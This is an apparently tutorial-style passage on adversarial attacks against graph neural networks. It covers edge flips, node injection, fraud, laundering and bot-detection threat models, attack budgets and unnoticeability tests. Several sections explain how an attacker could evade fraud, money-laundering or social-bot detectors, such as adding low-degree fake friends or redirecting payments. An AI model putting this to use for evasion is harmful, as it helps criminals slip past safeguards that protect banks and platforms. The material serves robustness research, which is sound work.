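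For a tabular foundation model, this independence holds only while the context stays fixed, as it did in the attacks by Djilani and colleagues. The model uses the same context rows for every prediction, so changing one row could affect many predictions. Djilani and colleagues cite an experiment on a simplified model of this kind, in which changing a single context row could force whatever prediction the attacker wanted.

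## How can changing an edge alter a prediction, and who can change it?

A loan applicant can change a trained model's decision only by changing the application, but an attacker can also change a GNN's score for an account by changing which other accounts it is connected to.

### One new friendship

Suppose a detector gives every account a number based on its profile, positive if the profile looks fake and negative if it looks genuine. It then replaces each number by the plain average of the account's own number and those of its friends. The target, a fake account, has 0.2, and its three friends have 1, 0.5 and −0.3. The average is

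(0.2 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.35,

which is positive, so the detector classifies the target as fake. The attacker now adds one friendship, with an account whose number is −2:

(0.2 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 2) / 5 = −0.12.

The target now counts as genuine, although no profile has changed. This one friendship moved the average by 0.47.

Removing friendships works less well here. Without the friend at 1, the average is still 0.13, and the attacker must also remove the friend at 0.5 to bring it down to −0.05. The attacker can only remove friends who are already in the average, but can search the whole network for the most useful account to add.

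The prediction for a target with many neighbours is harder to change. If the target has 30 friends and the same average of 0.35, the 31 numbers (its own and its friends') add up to 10.85. Five new friends at −2 leave the average at 0.02, and a sixth takes it to −0.03.

### What degree weighting changes

A GCN weights the link between nodes with degrees dᵢ and dⱼ by 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)). Suppose each of the target's three friends also has three friends. Every weight is then 1/4, and the weighted sum is again 0.35.

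The new friendship raises the target's degree to 4. The weight of its own number falls to 1/5 and that of each old friend to about 0.22, so these four numbers now contribute 0.31. The effect of the new friend depends on how many friends it has:

- If the target is its only friend, its weight is 1/√(5 × 2), or 0.32. It contributes −0.63, and the total falls to −0.32.
- If it has 100 friends, including the target, its weight is only 0.04. It contributes −0.09, and the total stays positive at 0.22.

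In this example, the new edge flips the class only if the new friend has at most seven friends, counting the target.

Degree weighting can also make a well-connected target easier to attack. If a target has 30 friends who each have 30 friends, and all their numbers are 0.35, two new friends at −2 with no other connections are enough to flip the target's class, compared with six under plain averaging. A newly created account is therefore a particularly effective neighbour. A real GCN also has trained weights and usually a second step, so these sums only show the effect of degree weighting alone.

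### How far one change spreads

A friendship is mutual, so one flip changes two entries of the adjacency matrix and gives both accounts a new neighbour. Suppose accounts 1 and 5 become friends in the five-account network used earlier, where 1, 2 and 3 are genuine and 4 and 5 are fake. The feature is again the share of posts that link to an outside site. After two steps of plain averaging, the values are:

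| Account | Before | After the new friendship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (genuine) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2 (genuine) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 3 (genuine) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 4 (fake) | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 5 (fake) | 0.76 | 0.55 |

All five values change, although accounts 2, 3 and 4 are not part of the friendship. If the detector flagged every account with a value above 0.58, this single edge would keep both fake accounts from being flagged.

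The number of layers limits how far the effect of flipping an edge spreads. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* explains that k rounds of message passing give a node information from up to k steps away. With plain averaging, a flip changes the representations of the edge's two end nodes in the first layer, their neighbours in the second, and so on, so after k layers the effect reaches k − 1 steps beyond the end nodes. In a GCN it reaches k steps, because the flip also changes the degrees of the end nodes, which changes the weight their neighbours give them in the first layer.

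Nodes in Cora, the citation network, have four links on average. If every node had exactly four and no neighbourhoods overlapped, adding an edge would affect 34 of a two-layer GCN's 2,708 predictions: those for the edge's 2 endpoints, their 8 neighbours and the 24 nodes one link further out. Most of these would probably shift slightly without changing class. An edge at a node with hundreds of links would affect many more.

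Before anyone had run the experiments, it was unclear whether these connections would help the attacker or the defender. Zügner and colleagues argued that a prediction based on many nodes together might be harder to change than one based on a single example, but that manipulating one node might also affect many others. The examples above show both effects. Under plain averaging, having thirty friends made the target's prediction harder to shift, and one friendship shifted the predictions for five accounts.

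### Target nodes and attacker nodes

On a graph, the node that the attacker wants the model to misclassify and the nodes that the attacker can edit may be different. Zügner and colleagues call them the target and the attacker nodes. If 𝒜 is the set of attacker nodes, their rule for permitted changes is:

- a feature of node u may change only if u is in 𝒜
- the edge between u and v may change only if u or v is in 𝒜.

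𝒜 contains only the target in a direct attack and excludes the target in an influencer attack. In an influencer attack, for example, a fraudster hijacks several accounts and edits them so that the model misclassifies an account the fraudster does not control. Because the rule requires only one end of an edge to be in 𝒜, it would let a hijacked account befriend the target. This would change the target's list of friends, so a strict influencer attack excludes that edge.

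The averaging example shows why an influencer attack is harder. Suppose the target's three friends have no other friends and the detector averages twice, giving the target a value of 0.31. One direct friendship with an otherwise unconnected account at −2 lowers this to −0.02. If the attacker instead hijacks the friend whose value is 1, connecting that friend to one account at −2 lowers the target's value only to 0.10. A second such connection lowers it to −0.01. If the detector averaged only once, the hijacked friend's new connections would not affect the target at all.

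Zügner and colleagues compared the two attacks on three networks. In each of five runs, they chose 40 nodes that a model had classified correctly. The attacker could make two more changes than the target had edges. In the influencer attack, the attacker could edit five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. A third, simple attack linked the target to random nodes from other classes. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after retraining on the changed graph.

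| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Direct attack | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Random new edges at the target | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Influencer attack | 67 | 62 | 86 |

On two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and a network of political blogs, PolBlogs, random edges at the target did more damage than a carefully computed attack through its neighbours (an influencer attack), so access to the target mattered more than skill in choosing the changes. The influencer attack was weakest on PolBlogs, perhaps because a blog has about 27 links on average and a change at a few neighbours has little weight.

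### Edges, features and new nodes

An attacker can change a graph in four basic ways. Each stands for a different action in the real world.

| Change | Effect on the matrices | In a social network | In a payment network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an edge | A 0 in A becomes 1 | Make a new friend | Pay a new recipient |
| Remove an edge | A 1 in A becomes 0 | End a friendship | Stop paying a recipient before the payments take place |
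| Edit a node's features | Entries in one row of X change | Rewrite a profile | Change the details of an account |
| Inject a node | A gains a row and a column, X gains a row | Register a new account | Open a new bank account |

Editing a node's features leaves every edge in place, but the edges still spread the effect to other nodes. In the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, changing edges affected the target more than changing features did. The strongest attack changed both and needed only about three changes on average to cause a misclassification.

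Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out how an attacker should change node features to move a model's outputs the most over the whole graph. They studied a simplified GCN without the ReLU step and limited the sum of the squared changes. The best attack moves the features of every node in the same direction, which depends only on the trained weights. The size of the change at each node depends only on the graph and is proportional to √(d + 1), where d is the node's degree.

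In the five-account network, d + 1 is 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which adds up to 15. Account 3 therefore gets 4/15 of the squared budget, or 27 per cent, and account 5 gets 13 per cent. Each neighbour gives account 3 less weight, consistent with the earlier finding that a neighbour with few edges has more influence, but account 3 has more neighbours, so its total influence is larger.

An attacker who controls only some of the nodes cannot follow this plan, so Mafi and colleagues keep the same proportions among the nodes that the attacker does control. They do not claim that this is the best choice, but in their tests it did better than spreading the changes evenly or picking nodes at random.

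### Injecting a new node

An attacker who injects a node leaves every existing node, feature and edge as it was. The attacker adds a node with invented features and connects it to existing nodes. If the new node has features x and a row of connections a, the changed matrices are:

A′ = [ A aᵀ ; a 0 ]   X′ = [ X ; x ]

The semicolons separate rows. The new matrices contain the old ones unchanged, but the predictions for old nodes can change because some of them have a new neighbour. The friend at −2 in the first example could be a new node, with a profile that the attacker wrote to change the prediction.

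*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) argues that adding nodes is more realistic than editing edges, because an attacker may be able to create accounts without having permission to change existing records. The paper's attacker targets a trained model without knowing its architecture, weights or gradients, but can submit a changed graph and see the resulting class scores. For each target, the attacker may add one node with one edge.

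Their method, TIRBA, builds the new node by trial and error:

1. It asks the model for the target's class scores and picks the second most likely class as the one to aim for.
2. It averages the features of accessible nodes that appear to belong to that class.
3. A neural network combines this average with information about the target and its surroundings to propose features for the new node.
4. TIRBA connects the new node to the target and asks the model for new scores.
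5. The proposal earns a reward according to how far the scores have moved away from the model's original answer. A second network estimates the expected reward, which makes training more stable.

On Cora, a GCN misclassified 19.8 per cent of the nodes before the attack, 23.7 per cent after the addition of a random node, and 63.8 per cent after TIRBA. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, the three figures were 23.7, 62.8 and 88.8 per cent. The Cora result is stronger evidence for the method, because adding a random node caused most of the damage on Pubmed.

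These experiments did not test TIRBA's ability to choose which nodes to connect to, because the attacker had only one edge and the method always uses its first edge to reach the target. The comparison therefore shows how much an attacker can gain by choosing good features for a single new neighbour. In the published formula, those features are values between 0 and 1, whereas a real paper in Cora either contains a word or doesn't.

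An attacker who wants to affect many nodes may connect new nodes to the existing nodes with the highest degree. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attack that does this so that the new nodes' features and labels spread to many others during training. In a GCN, a new node has a weaker effect on a neighbor with a higher degree. A new node with one edge has a weight of 0.32 at a target whose degree becomes 4, but only 0.07 at a node whose degree becomes 100. The high-degree node then passes this weaker effect on to its 99 other neighbors.

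### One shared graph or many separate ones

In node classification, all nodes share one graph. An attacker with a single target can choose the best changes for that node and ignore the rest. A tester who attacks 40 nodes this way starts from the original graph each time. Zügner and colleagues reported that a GCN classified only 1 per cent of its targets correctly, but each target had its own changed graph. The result does not mean that one changed graph made the model misclassify 99 per cent of the nodes.

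Günnemann explains that attacking a whole graph is harder than attacking the prediction for one node, because a single changed graph has to alter many predictions. An edge change that causes a wrong prediction for one node may have no effect on the prediction for another, or may even correct it.

In graph classification, the model makes one prediction for an entire graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* gives the example of predicting whether a molecule inhibits the growth of bacteria. Each molecule is a separate graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Once the model is trained, changing a bond in one molecule does not affect the prediction for another, so each molecule can have its own budget, as an image can.

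For a molecule, the model combines the values of all the atoms into one result after message passing, for example by adding them up. A change at any atom can therefore affect the prediction, and the number of layers does not limit how far the change can reach.

Node injection also works against such models. *PEANUT* (2026) adds nodes under a limit on their connections and reduces performance on whole-graph tasks, including graph regression, where the model predicts a number for each graph. The attacker needs the numerical values the model computes for individual nodes but does not have to train a substitute model.

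### Which edges an account holder controls

Most published attacks limit the number of changes, but that limit alone still lets the attacker change any edge in the graph. Günnemann notes that a real attacker is more likely to have access to only a few nodes, which may not include the target.

Suppose the attacker runs accounts 4 and 5 in the five-account network, which has ten pairs of accounts. The attacker alone decides whether 4 and 5 are friends. Six other pairs contain one of the attacker's accounts and one genuine account. The attacker can end these friendships alone, but can start one only if the other user accepts. To change whether two genuine accounts are friends, as in the last three pairs, the attacker would have to hijack one of the accounts, persuade its owner, or tamper with the platform's records.

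In a larger network, the attacker controls a much smaller share of the pairs of accounts. An attacker who runs 10 of 2,708 accounts fully controls 45 pairs, and another 26,980 pairs join one of those accounts to another user's. The attacker cannot change the remaining 3.6 million pairs, which make up more than 99 per cent of the total.

On some platforms, one account can follow another without its permission. Each follow is a directed edge, and the follower chooses whether to create it. An attacker's account can follow almost anyone, but it gains a genuine follower only if another user decides to follow it.

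*My Brother Helps Me* (2023) injects accounts into a social network to mislead detectors of social bots. It normally gives each new account zero followers, because an attacker would have to buy them. The paper argues that an attack which works without followers should work with any number of them, since accounts with more followers are more likely to pass as human. That correlation does not guarantee success in every case, so the paper also tests the attack with 600 followers per new account. On TwiBot-22, a collection of Twitter accounts, the attack's average success rate in this test ranged from 74 to 93 per cent across four models, and the detectors flagged between 3 and 18 per cent of the new accounts as bots. Each new account also had 18,000 posts, even under this relaxed requirement, so adding one row to the feature matrix can take an attacker a lot of work.

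*RoBCtrl* (2025) describes another option, in which attackers use their existing bot accounts to interact more with real users and so avoid detection. Before the attack, real users interacted mainly with one another, and bots had more connections to other bots. Afterwards, the share of connections between bots and real users was noticeably higher, and the detectors did worse. Attackers can create these edges without the other user's consent if an interaction such as a reply counts as an edge, but they need real users to agree if only accepted friendships count.

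### Which payments a criminal controls

Unlike friendships, bank transfers have a direction and can occur many times between the same two accounts. Both differences matter for the threat model, and an adjacency matrix of zeros and ones cannot record both. *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* (Heijmans, 2026), a master's thesis on detecting money laundering, instead uses a multigraph, in which each payment is a separate edge with its own amount, currency and time.

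The thesis describes the graph with an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. The sender gets −1 and the recipient +1. If account 4 pays account 5 twice and account 3 once, the matrix is:

| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Account 3** | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Account 4** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Account 5** | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Removing an edge would mean erasing a payment from the bank's records, which a customer cannot do once the payment has settled. Heijmans therefore allows the attacker only to redirect payments, keeping the sender and changing the recipient, as a launderer could arrange for future transfers. To redirect payment 2 to account 3, the attacker moves the +1 in payment 2's column up to the row for account 3.

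Heijmans tested this attack on artificial networks, each with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The model had to recognise 11 patterns associated with laundering, such as money that passes through several accounts and returns to its origin. Heijmans scored it by PR-AUC, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases and has a maximum of 100 per cent. When an attacker with full knowledge of the model redirected 10 per cent of the payments, the average PR-AUC over the patterns fell from 99 to 80 per cent. Training on attacked networks raised it to about 88 per cent.

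The damage varied with the pattern. For cycles of five or six accounts, PR-AUC dropped from nearly 100 to below 65 per cent. For accounts that send an unusually large number of payments, it stayed near 100 per cent. Redirecting a payment doesn't change who sent it, so this attacker cannot alter how many payments an account sends. An attacker who could also add or cancel payments could change that number.

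The rule about settled payments makes the attack more realistic, but the thesis still lets the attacker redirect any payment in the network, including one between two strangers. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) separates a "criminal" threat model from an unconstrained one, in which the attacker can redirect any transaction to any account. The paper calls the unconstrained model implausible because the attacker can change legitimate transactions between accounts that the attacker does not control.

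On four artificial datasets, the unconstrained attack reduced PR-AUC by 39 to 70 per cent when it could redirect 10 per cent of all transactions. In the criminal version, the percentage applies only to illicit transactions, which are a small minority. For example, if 1,000 of a million transactions are illicit, a 10 per cent limit allows 100 changes in the criminal version and 100,000 in the unconstrained one. The large drop in PR-AUC therefore shows how sensitive the model is to widespread changes, but it is weak evidence of what a launderer could achieve.

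Launderers can also do more than add or remove a single edge. *TransXion* (2026), a collection of artificial transactions for testing detectors, includes suspicious activity made with four kinds of edit: inserting intermediary accounts, merging similar accounts, splitting a flow among several recipients, and adjusting amounts or times. Every edit must keep senders and recipients valid, amounts non-negative, and times in a consistent order. Suppose a launderer sends money from account A to account B through a new account M instead of directly. This removes one edge from the graph and adds one node and two edges. The launderer must control A and M, but not B, which only receives the money.

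## How is an attacker's budget counted on a graph?

A launderer who routes a payment through a new account makes one edit, or four changes to the graph if the removed edge, the new node and the two new edges are counted separately. A budget therefore needs a unit, which for attacks on edges is usually the edge flip.

The L∞ limit that researchers use for images does not work for flips, which always change an entry by 1. A limit below 1, such as 8/255, permits no flips, and a limit of 1 permits every flip. With a limit of 1, an attacker on the five-account network, which has ten pairs of accounts, could choose any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graphs, including one with no friendships and one in which all the accounts are friends.

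Every changed entry changes by 1, so the L2 distance is the square root of the number of changed entries, and limiting the L2 distance is equivalent to limiting that number.

The remaining option is the L0 distance, which counts flips. On the five-account network, a budget of two flips permits only 56 of the 1,024 graphs. Günnemann notes that any measure of the difference between graphs could define the perturbation set, but many are too slow to compute. One example is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into another when nobody knows which nodes correspond. An attacked graph keeps its list of nodes, so counting flips only requires comparing its adjacency matrix with the original one.

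### Why the formula has 2Δ

For a graph without directions, the budget often appears as

‖A − A′‖₀ ≤ 2Δ.

*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) both write a budget of Δ edge flips as an L0 distance of 2Δ, because each flip changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, one in each node's row.

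The factor of two does not double the attacker's budget. It disappears if the formula counts only the entries above the diagonal, where each pair of nodes appears once. Directed graphs do not need it either, because a follow from account 1 to account 5 is a single entry.

### Fixed, relative and shared budgets

In a single-node attack, the simplest budget is a fixed number of flips for each target. Lan and Yuan's attack, for example, gave each target one new node with one edge. But a fixed number of flips can change a larger share of a target's edges when the target has few. Five flips can remove every edge of a node that has two, but only a sixth of the edges of a node that has thirty. Ngo and colleagues found in their benchmark that nodes with many edges are more resilient.

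Many papers therefore tie the budget to the target's degree d. Zügner and colleagues allowed d + 2 changes, while Mujkanovic and colleagues used a budget of d in their main comparison. With d edge flips, an attacker can remove all of a target's edges or double their number. Replacing every neighbour with a new one takes 2d flips, because each replacement requires a removal and an addition.

A whole-graph attack usually has one shared budget, stated as a percentage of the graph's edges. Liu and colleagues say it is generally no more than 5 per cent. Mujkanovic and colleagues used 5 per cent for changes made after training and 2.5 per cent for changes made before it. The attacker can divide the budget freely among the nodes unless the threat model also caps the changes to each node.

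The table shows how many flips each rule permits at a node with 2 edges and at a node with 30. The last row uses a version of Cora with 5,278 edges.

| Rule | Node with 2 edges | Node with 30 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Degree plus two | 4 | 32 |
| Equal to the degree | 2 | 30 |
| Cap at half the degree | 1 | 15 |
| 5 per cent of all edges, no cap | 263 | 263 |

A budget can also cover a group of targets. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies groups of fraudsters who inject new nodes to hide the whole group. It sets separate limits on the number of new nodes and the number of their edges, and argues that the budget should grow with the group's combined degree. The edge limit also keeps the new nodes' average degree below a threshold set relative to the whole graph's average degree, so an attacker cannot get around a tight node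 limit by giving each new node thousands of edges.

If the attacker can also change features, both kinds of change can share a budget. Zügner and colleagues added the number of flipped edges to the number of changed feature entries and required the sum to be at most Δ. With Δ = 5, an attacker could flip two edges and change three words. Adding a word to a paper therefore uses as much of the budget as adding a citation. Separate budgets avoid treating the two changes as equal, but they require choosing two limits.

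### A limit for the graph and a cap for each node

Günnemann gives a formula that combines a limit on the whole graph with a cap for each node. With the factor of two written out, it is:

Φ(G) = { (A′, X′) : ‖A − A′‖₀ ≤ 2Δ, ‖Aᵢ − A′ᵢ‖₀ ≤ Δᵢ for every node i, and X′ = X }

Aᵢ is row i of the adjacency matrix, which lists the edges of node i, and Δᵢ is that node's cap. The condition X′ = X keeps all features unchanged. The caps need no factor of two because a flip changes only one entry in the row of each node it joins, and so uses one unit of each node's cap.

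The caps also limit the total number of flips to half their sum, because each flip counts toward two nodes' caps. If every cap is half the node's degree, the total is at most half the number of edges, whatever the value of Δ.

### Five per cent of Cora

Five per cent of 5,278 edges is 263.9, which rounds down to 263 flips. The average degree in this network is 2 × 5,278 / 2,708, or about 3.9.

If no two flips share a node, the 263 flips touch 526 nodes, or 19 per cent of the network, and each of these nodes gains or loses one edge. An attacker with no limit on flips per node could instead use 260 of the flips to give 26 nodes ten new edges each. A node with four neighbours would then have fourteen, ten of them chosen by the attacker. The attacker could also put all 263 flips, 67 times the average degree, on one node.

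With 263 removals, an attacker can also cut off 65 nodes with four edges each, or 131 nodes with two edges each, if no two of the chosen nodes are neighbours. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) raise this concern about L0 budgets in general in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Most nodes in real networks have few edges, so a limit that looks small for the whole graph can still separate many nodes from their original neighbours. Whether such a node should keep its original class is a separate question.

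The number of flips also depends on the version of Cora. Kipf and Welling list 5,429 links, 5 per cent of which is 271. The version with 5,278 edges counts each linked pair of papers once. Many attack papers keep only the largest connected part of the network, which has 5,069 edges and allows 253 flips. Software that stores every edge in both directions reports 10,556 edges, and mistakenly taking 5 per cent of that would double the budget to 527.

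Cora-ML is a different network from Cora, despite the similar name. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) gives its average degree as 5.68 and reports that a 5 per cent budget allows 798 changes. If each change were a flip, the network would have 15,960 edges and, at that average degree, about 5,600 nodes, roughly twice as many as it has. The changes are therefore probably matrix entries, two per flip, which makes 399 flips. That is still 70 times the average degree, so the correction does not weaken the paper's argument that such a budget is too permissive without caps.

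### How LR-BCD enforces the caps

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues wrote their paper partly because they knew of no whole-graph attack that limited the changes at each node, although single-node attacks already limited changes at the target. Their attack, Locally constrained Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (LR-BCD), adds per-node limits to PR-BCD, an earlier method that limits only the total number of changes.

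Both methods treat a flip as something that can happen partway, so that they can use gradients. The search runs as follows:

1. Choose a random block of node pairs, because working with all pairs at once would take too much memory on a large graph.
2. Give each pair in the block a value between 0 (no flip) and 1 (a complete flip), and use the gradient to raise the values of flips that increase the model's error.
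3. Reduce the values until they fit the budget.
4. Replace the least useful pairs in the block with new random ones and repeat, 400 times in the main experiments.
5. Turn the remaining values into complete flips.

PR-BCD and LR-BCD differ mainly in step 3. PR-BCD limits only the total, so it can quickly find the permitted values closest to those the gradient step produced. LR-BCD also has a cap for every node, which turns this into a problem known to be hard, so it uses a greedy rule instead. It sorts the flips by value and goes through them in order, accepting a flip if there is room in the total budget and in the caps of both nodes. It uses the same rule in step 5, so the final graph meets every limit.

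Suppose the total budget on the five-account network is two flips, and each account's cap is half its degree, rounded down. The degrees are 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the caps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. With invented values for five possible flips, LR-BCD would decide:

| Pair | Value | Caps left at the two accounts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 0.9 | 1 and 0 | Reject |
| 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 1 and 1 | Accept |
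| 2 and 4 | 0.7 | 1 and 0 | Reject |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0 and 1 | Reject |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | Accept |

Without the caps, the attacker would take the top two flips, both involving account 1. The greedy rule can also miss the best choice. Here it accepts flips with a total value of 1.3, but flipping 2–4 and 1–3 would give 1.4 and still satisfy all the limits.

A cap of half the degree, rounded down, is strict for nodes with few edges. A node with one edge has a cap of zero, so the attacker cannot change its edges, and a node with two or three edges has a cap of one. According to Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, so most have a cap of zero or one.

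### What happens without caps

In tests on Cora-ML with total budgets of 10 and 25 per cent, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues found that most of the nodes PR-BCD attacked successfully had more edges changed than they originally had. Even the 25 per cent budget allowed only about 0.7 flips per target on average, but the attack succeeded by concentrating them on some of the targets.

Caps made little difference when the total budget was small. At 5 per cent, a GCN classified 66.0 per cent of the test nodes correctly under LR-BCD, which has caps, and 66.2 per cent under PR-BCD, which does not. At 25 per cent, the figures were 48.5 and 38.0 per cent. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues found that LR-BCD without its caps did about as much damage as PR-BCD, so the caps, rather than differences in how the two attacks search, account for most of the gap.

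The caps also affected what a model learned from adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked graphs. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues used GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give information from nodes at each distance. On a small social network, a GPRGNN trained against attacks without caps learned to almost ignore the edges. Ignoring edges makes a model hard to attack through them, but it also removes the reason for using a graph. A GPRGNN trained against attacks with caps was robust and still used information from neighbouring nodes.

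These results support having caps, but do not show that half the degree is the right cap. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues chose it because it seemed reasonable on most of their datasets, and used a quarter of the degree on a much larger citation network. They acknowledge having no clear method for finding the best cap and leave the choice to experts in each application.

### Wasted flips

Two attackers with the same budget can do very different amounts of damage, because a whole-graph attacker gains nothing from further changes to a node that the model already misclassifies. Liu and colleagues found that a common attack objective encourages this waste. The objective is −ln p for each node, where p is the probability that the model gives to the node's original class. Its slope has size 1/p, which is 2.5 at p = 0.4 but 10 at p = 0.1. The lower a node's probability already is, the more weight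 the gradient gives to attacking it again.

In a two-class example from Liu and colleagues, removing an edge lowers the probability of one node's correct class from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves its neighbour's at 0.6. The model now misclassifies the first node, so the attacker should turn to the neighbour, but the gradient still directs the attack to the first node. Liu and colleagues replaced the objective with one that lowers this probability directly, which gives every node the same weight.

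### Equal counts and unequal costs

Under an L0 budget, every flip counts as equally difficult. This is wrong for the attacker who runs accounts 4 and 5 in the five-account network. Changing the friendship between those two accounts uses one unit of the budget, and so does ending the friendship between accounts 1 and 2, neither of which the attacker controls.

A weighted budget gives each pair of nodes its own cost cᵢⱼ, in the same spirit as the cost limits for tables:

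Σ cᵢⱼ |Aᵢⱼ − A′ᵢⱼ| ≤ B, with each pair counted once.

If every cost is 1, this is the ordinary budget with B = Δ. Suppose a flip costs 1 between two of the attacker's own accounts, 10 between one of them and a genuine account, and 100 between two genuine accounts. With B = 20, the attacker can change two friendships between its own accounts and genuine ones, but cannot remove the friendship between genuine accounts 1 and 2. An ordinary budget of two flips would allow that removal.

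*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* tested such categories alongside equal costs and costs drawn at random from an interval. It reports both the number of changed edges and their total cost, so readers can see when an attack makes many low-cost changes instead of a few high-cost ones. The cost values were only meant to simulate different situations, so they are not evidence of real attackers' costs.

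Adding an edge can also count for more of the budget than removing one. *ATEX-CF* (2026) tests this with a method that explains a prediction by looking for a small change to the graph that would alter the prediction, which is close to the attacker's problem. As additions counted for more relative to removals, the method chose more removals and changed fewer predictions. It stopped adding edges once a single addition exceeded the whole budget. The same weighting could weaken many attacks, since Mujkanovic and colleagues note that earlier attacks tended to add edges between dissimilar nodes.

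Counting every change equally is especially doubtful when edges have times. In *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025) attack models that predict future connections in such graphs. Each edge is an event that joins two nodes at a particular time, and the attacker may add or remove events before training, up to a fraction of the original number. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this limit counts all changes equally and that creating a new connection could be easier to detect than deleting a weak one, but they leave unequal counting to future work.

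This limitation matters because the claim that the attack is stealthy rests partly on its making few changes. The attack adds connections that are very unlikely under a substitute model. A platform that looks for unlikely connections could notice a few of these more easily than many ordinary ones.

Counting all flips equally can still help a defender who knows only a lower bound on their costs, as with tables. If every flip costs at least 10, an attacker with a budget of 200 can make at most 20, so a model that withstands every set of up to 20 flips also withstands this attacker. A model that fails against some set of 20 flips may still withstand the attacker, because some of those flips may exceed the budget.

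### Checking a stated budget

Before comparing two results, it helps to convert both budgets to flips and ask:

- What is one unit? A budget of 100 is 100 flips if it counts edges, but 50 if it counts matrix entries. In *Blackknife* (2026), an attack on graphs with several types of nodes or edges, a unit is one deletion paired with one addition, so 100 units are 200 flips.
- Does each target have its own budget, or do all targets share one? Separate budgets do not add up in a single graph.
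- What is the percentage a percentage of? Gosch, Geisler and colleagues calculate theirs from half the combined degree of the targets. If the targets are a tenth of Cora's nodes and have the average degree, 5 per cent is about 26 flips, compared with 263 for the whole graph.
- How many flips can fall on one node, and how does that compare with its degree? If the paper gives no cap, the answer is usually the whole budget.
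- Do changes to features, or new nodes, count towards the same limit?
- Which pairs of nodes can the attacker change, and do they all cost the same?
- How much of the budget did the attack use? In one test with a budget of 5, in which adding an edge cost half as much as removing one, *ATEX-CF* changed only 1.69 edges on average.

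## When does a changed graph still have the same correct answer?

Researchers limit the number of edge flips partly so that the correct answer stays the same. As with images, changing the prediction is not a mistake if the correct class has changed too.

Anyone can look at an altered photograph and tell whether its correct label has changed, but Zügner and colleagues point out that large graphs do not suit visual inspection. Nobody can look at a network of 2,708 papers with 263 altered links and see whether a given paper still belongs to its old topic. Researchers therefore assume that adding or removing a small number of links leaves the correct answer unchanged.

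Whether a change is noticeable is a separate question from whether it alters the correct answer. If a fake account adds 500 friends overnight, the change is easy to notice, but the account is still fake. Much of the work on graphs has studied what an observer would notice and has assumed that an unnoticed change does not alter the correct answer.

### Keeping the degrees similar

Zügner and colleagues argued that a budget might not be enough, especially if the attacker needs a large one, so they also required the changed graph to keep roughly the same degree distribution, the share of nodes with one edge, two edges and so on. In many real networks this distribution is close to a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). If α is 2, nodes with ten edges are a quarter as common as nodes with five.

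Their test asks whether one power law fits both graphs about as well as two separate ones. It has four steps:

1. Estimate α for the original graph, with α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½)). The sum covers the n nodes that have at least d_min edges.
2. Do the same for the changed graph, and again for the two lists of degrees pooled together.
3. Calculate the log-likelihood of the degrees, which measures how well a power law fits them, once with a separate α for each graph and once with the pooled α.
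4. Subtract the pooled log-likelihood from the separate one and double the result. This gives the test statistic Λ.

In the five-account network, the degrees are 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With d_min = 1, the estimate of α is 1.75. If accounts 1 and 5 become friends, it falls to 1.65, because well-connected accounts are now more common. The pooled estimate is 1.70. (Five nodes are far too few for a real test.)

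For two large, independent samples from the same power law, Λ follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A statistician would usually conclude that the samples come from different power laws if Λ exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance 5 per cent of the time. Zügner and colleagues set the limit at about 0.004, which independent samples from the same power law would exceed 95 per cent of the time. They reasoned that someone looking for tampering would rather investigate many false alarms than miss an attack.

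The limit is less strict than it sounds because the two lists of degrees are not independent. They start out identical, so Λ starts at 0, and each flip changes only two entries. In a network with thousands of nodes, an attacker can often make several flips before Λ reaches 0.004. The attack checks every candidate flip and discards those that would break the limit.

### Keeping the words plausible

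For papers whose features are words, Zügner and colleagues added a test based on which words occur together. Removing a word always passes, since it creates no new combination. To test an added word, they calculate the probability of reaching it by picking one of the paper's original words at random, then randomly picking a word that appears with it somewhere in the data. The added word passes if that probability is high enough.

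Suppose a paper contains "neural", which has appeared with 4 other words, and "network", which has appeared with 10. A word that has appeared with both has a probability of ½ × (1/4 + 1/10) = 0.175, the highest possible. The threshold is half that, 0.0875. A word that has appeared only with "neural" has a probability of 0.125 and passes, while one that has appeared only with "network" has 0.05 and fails, because appearing with a very common word adds little to the probability.

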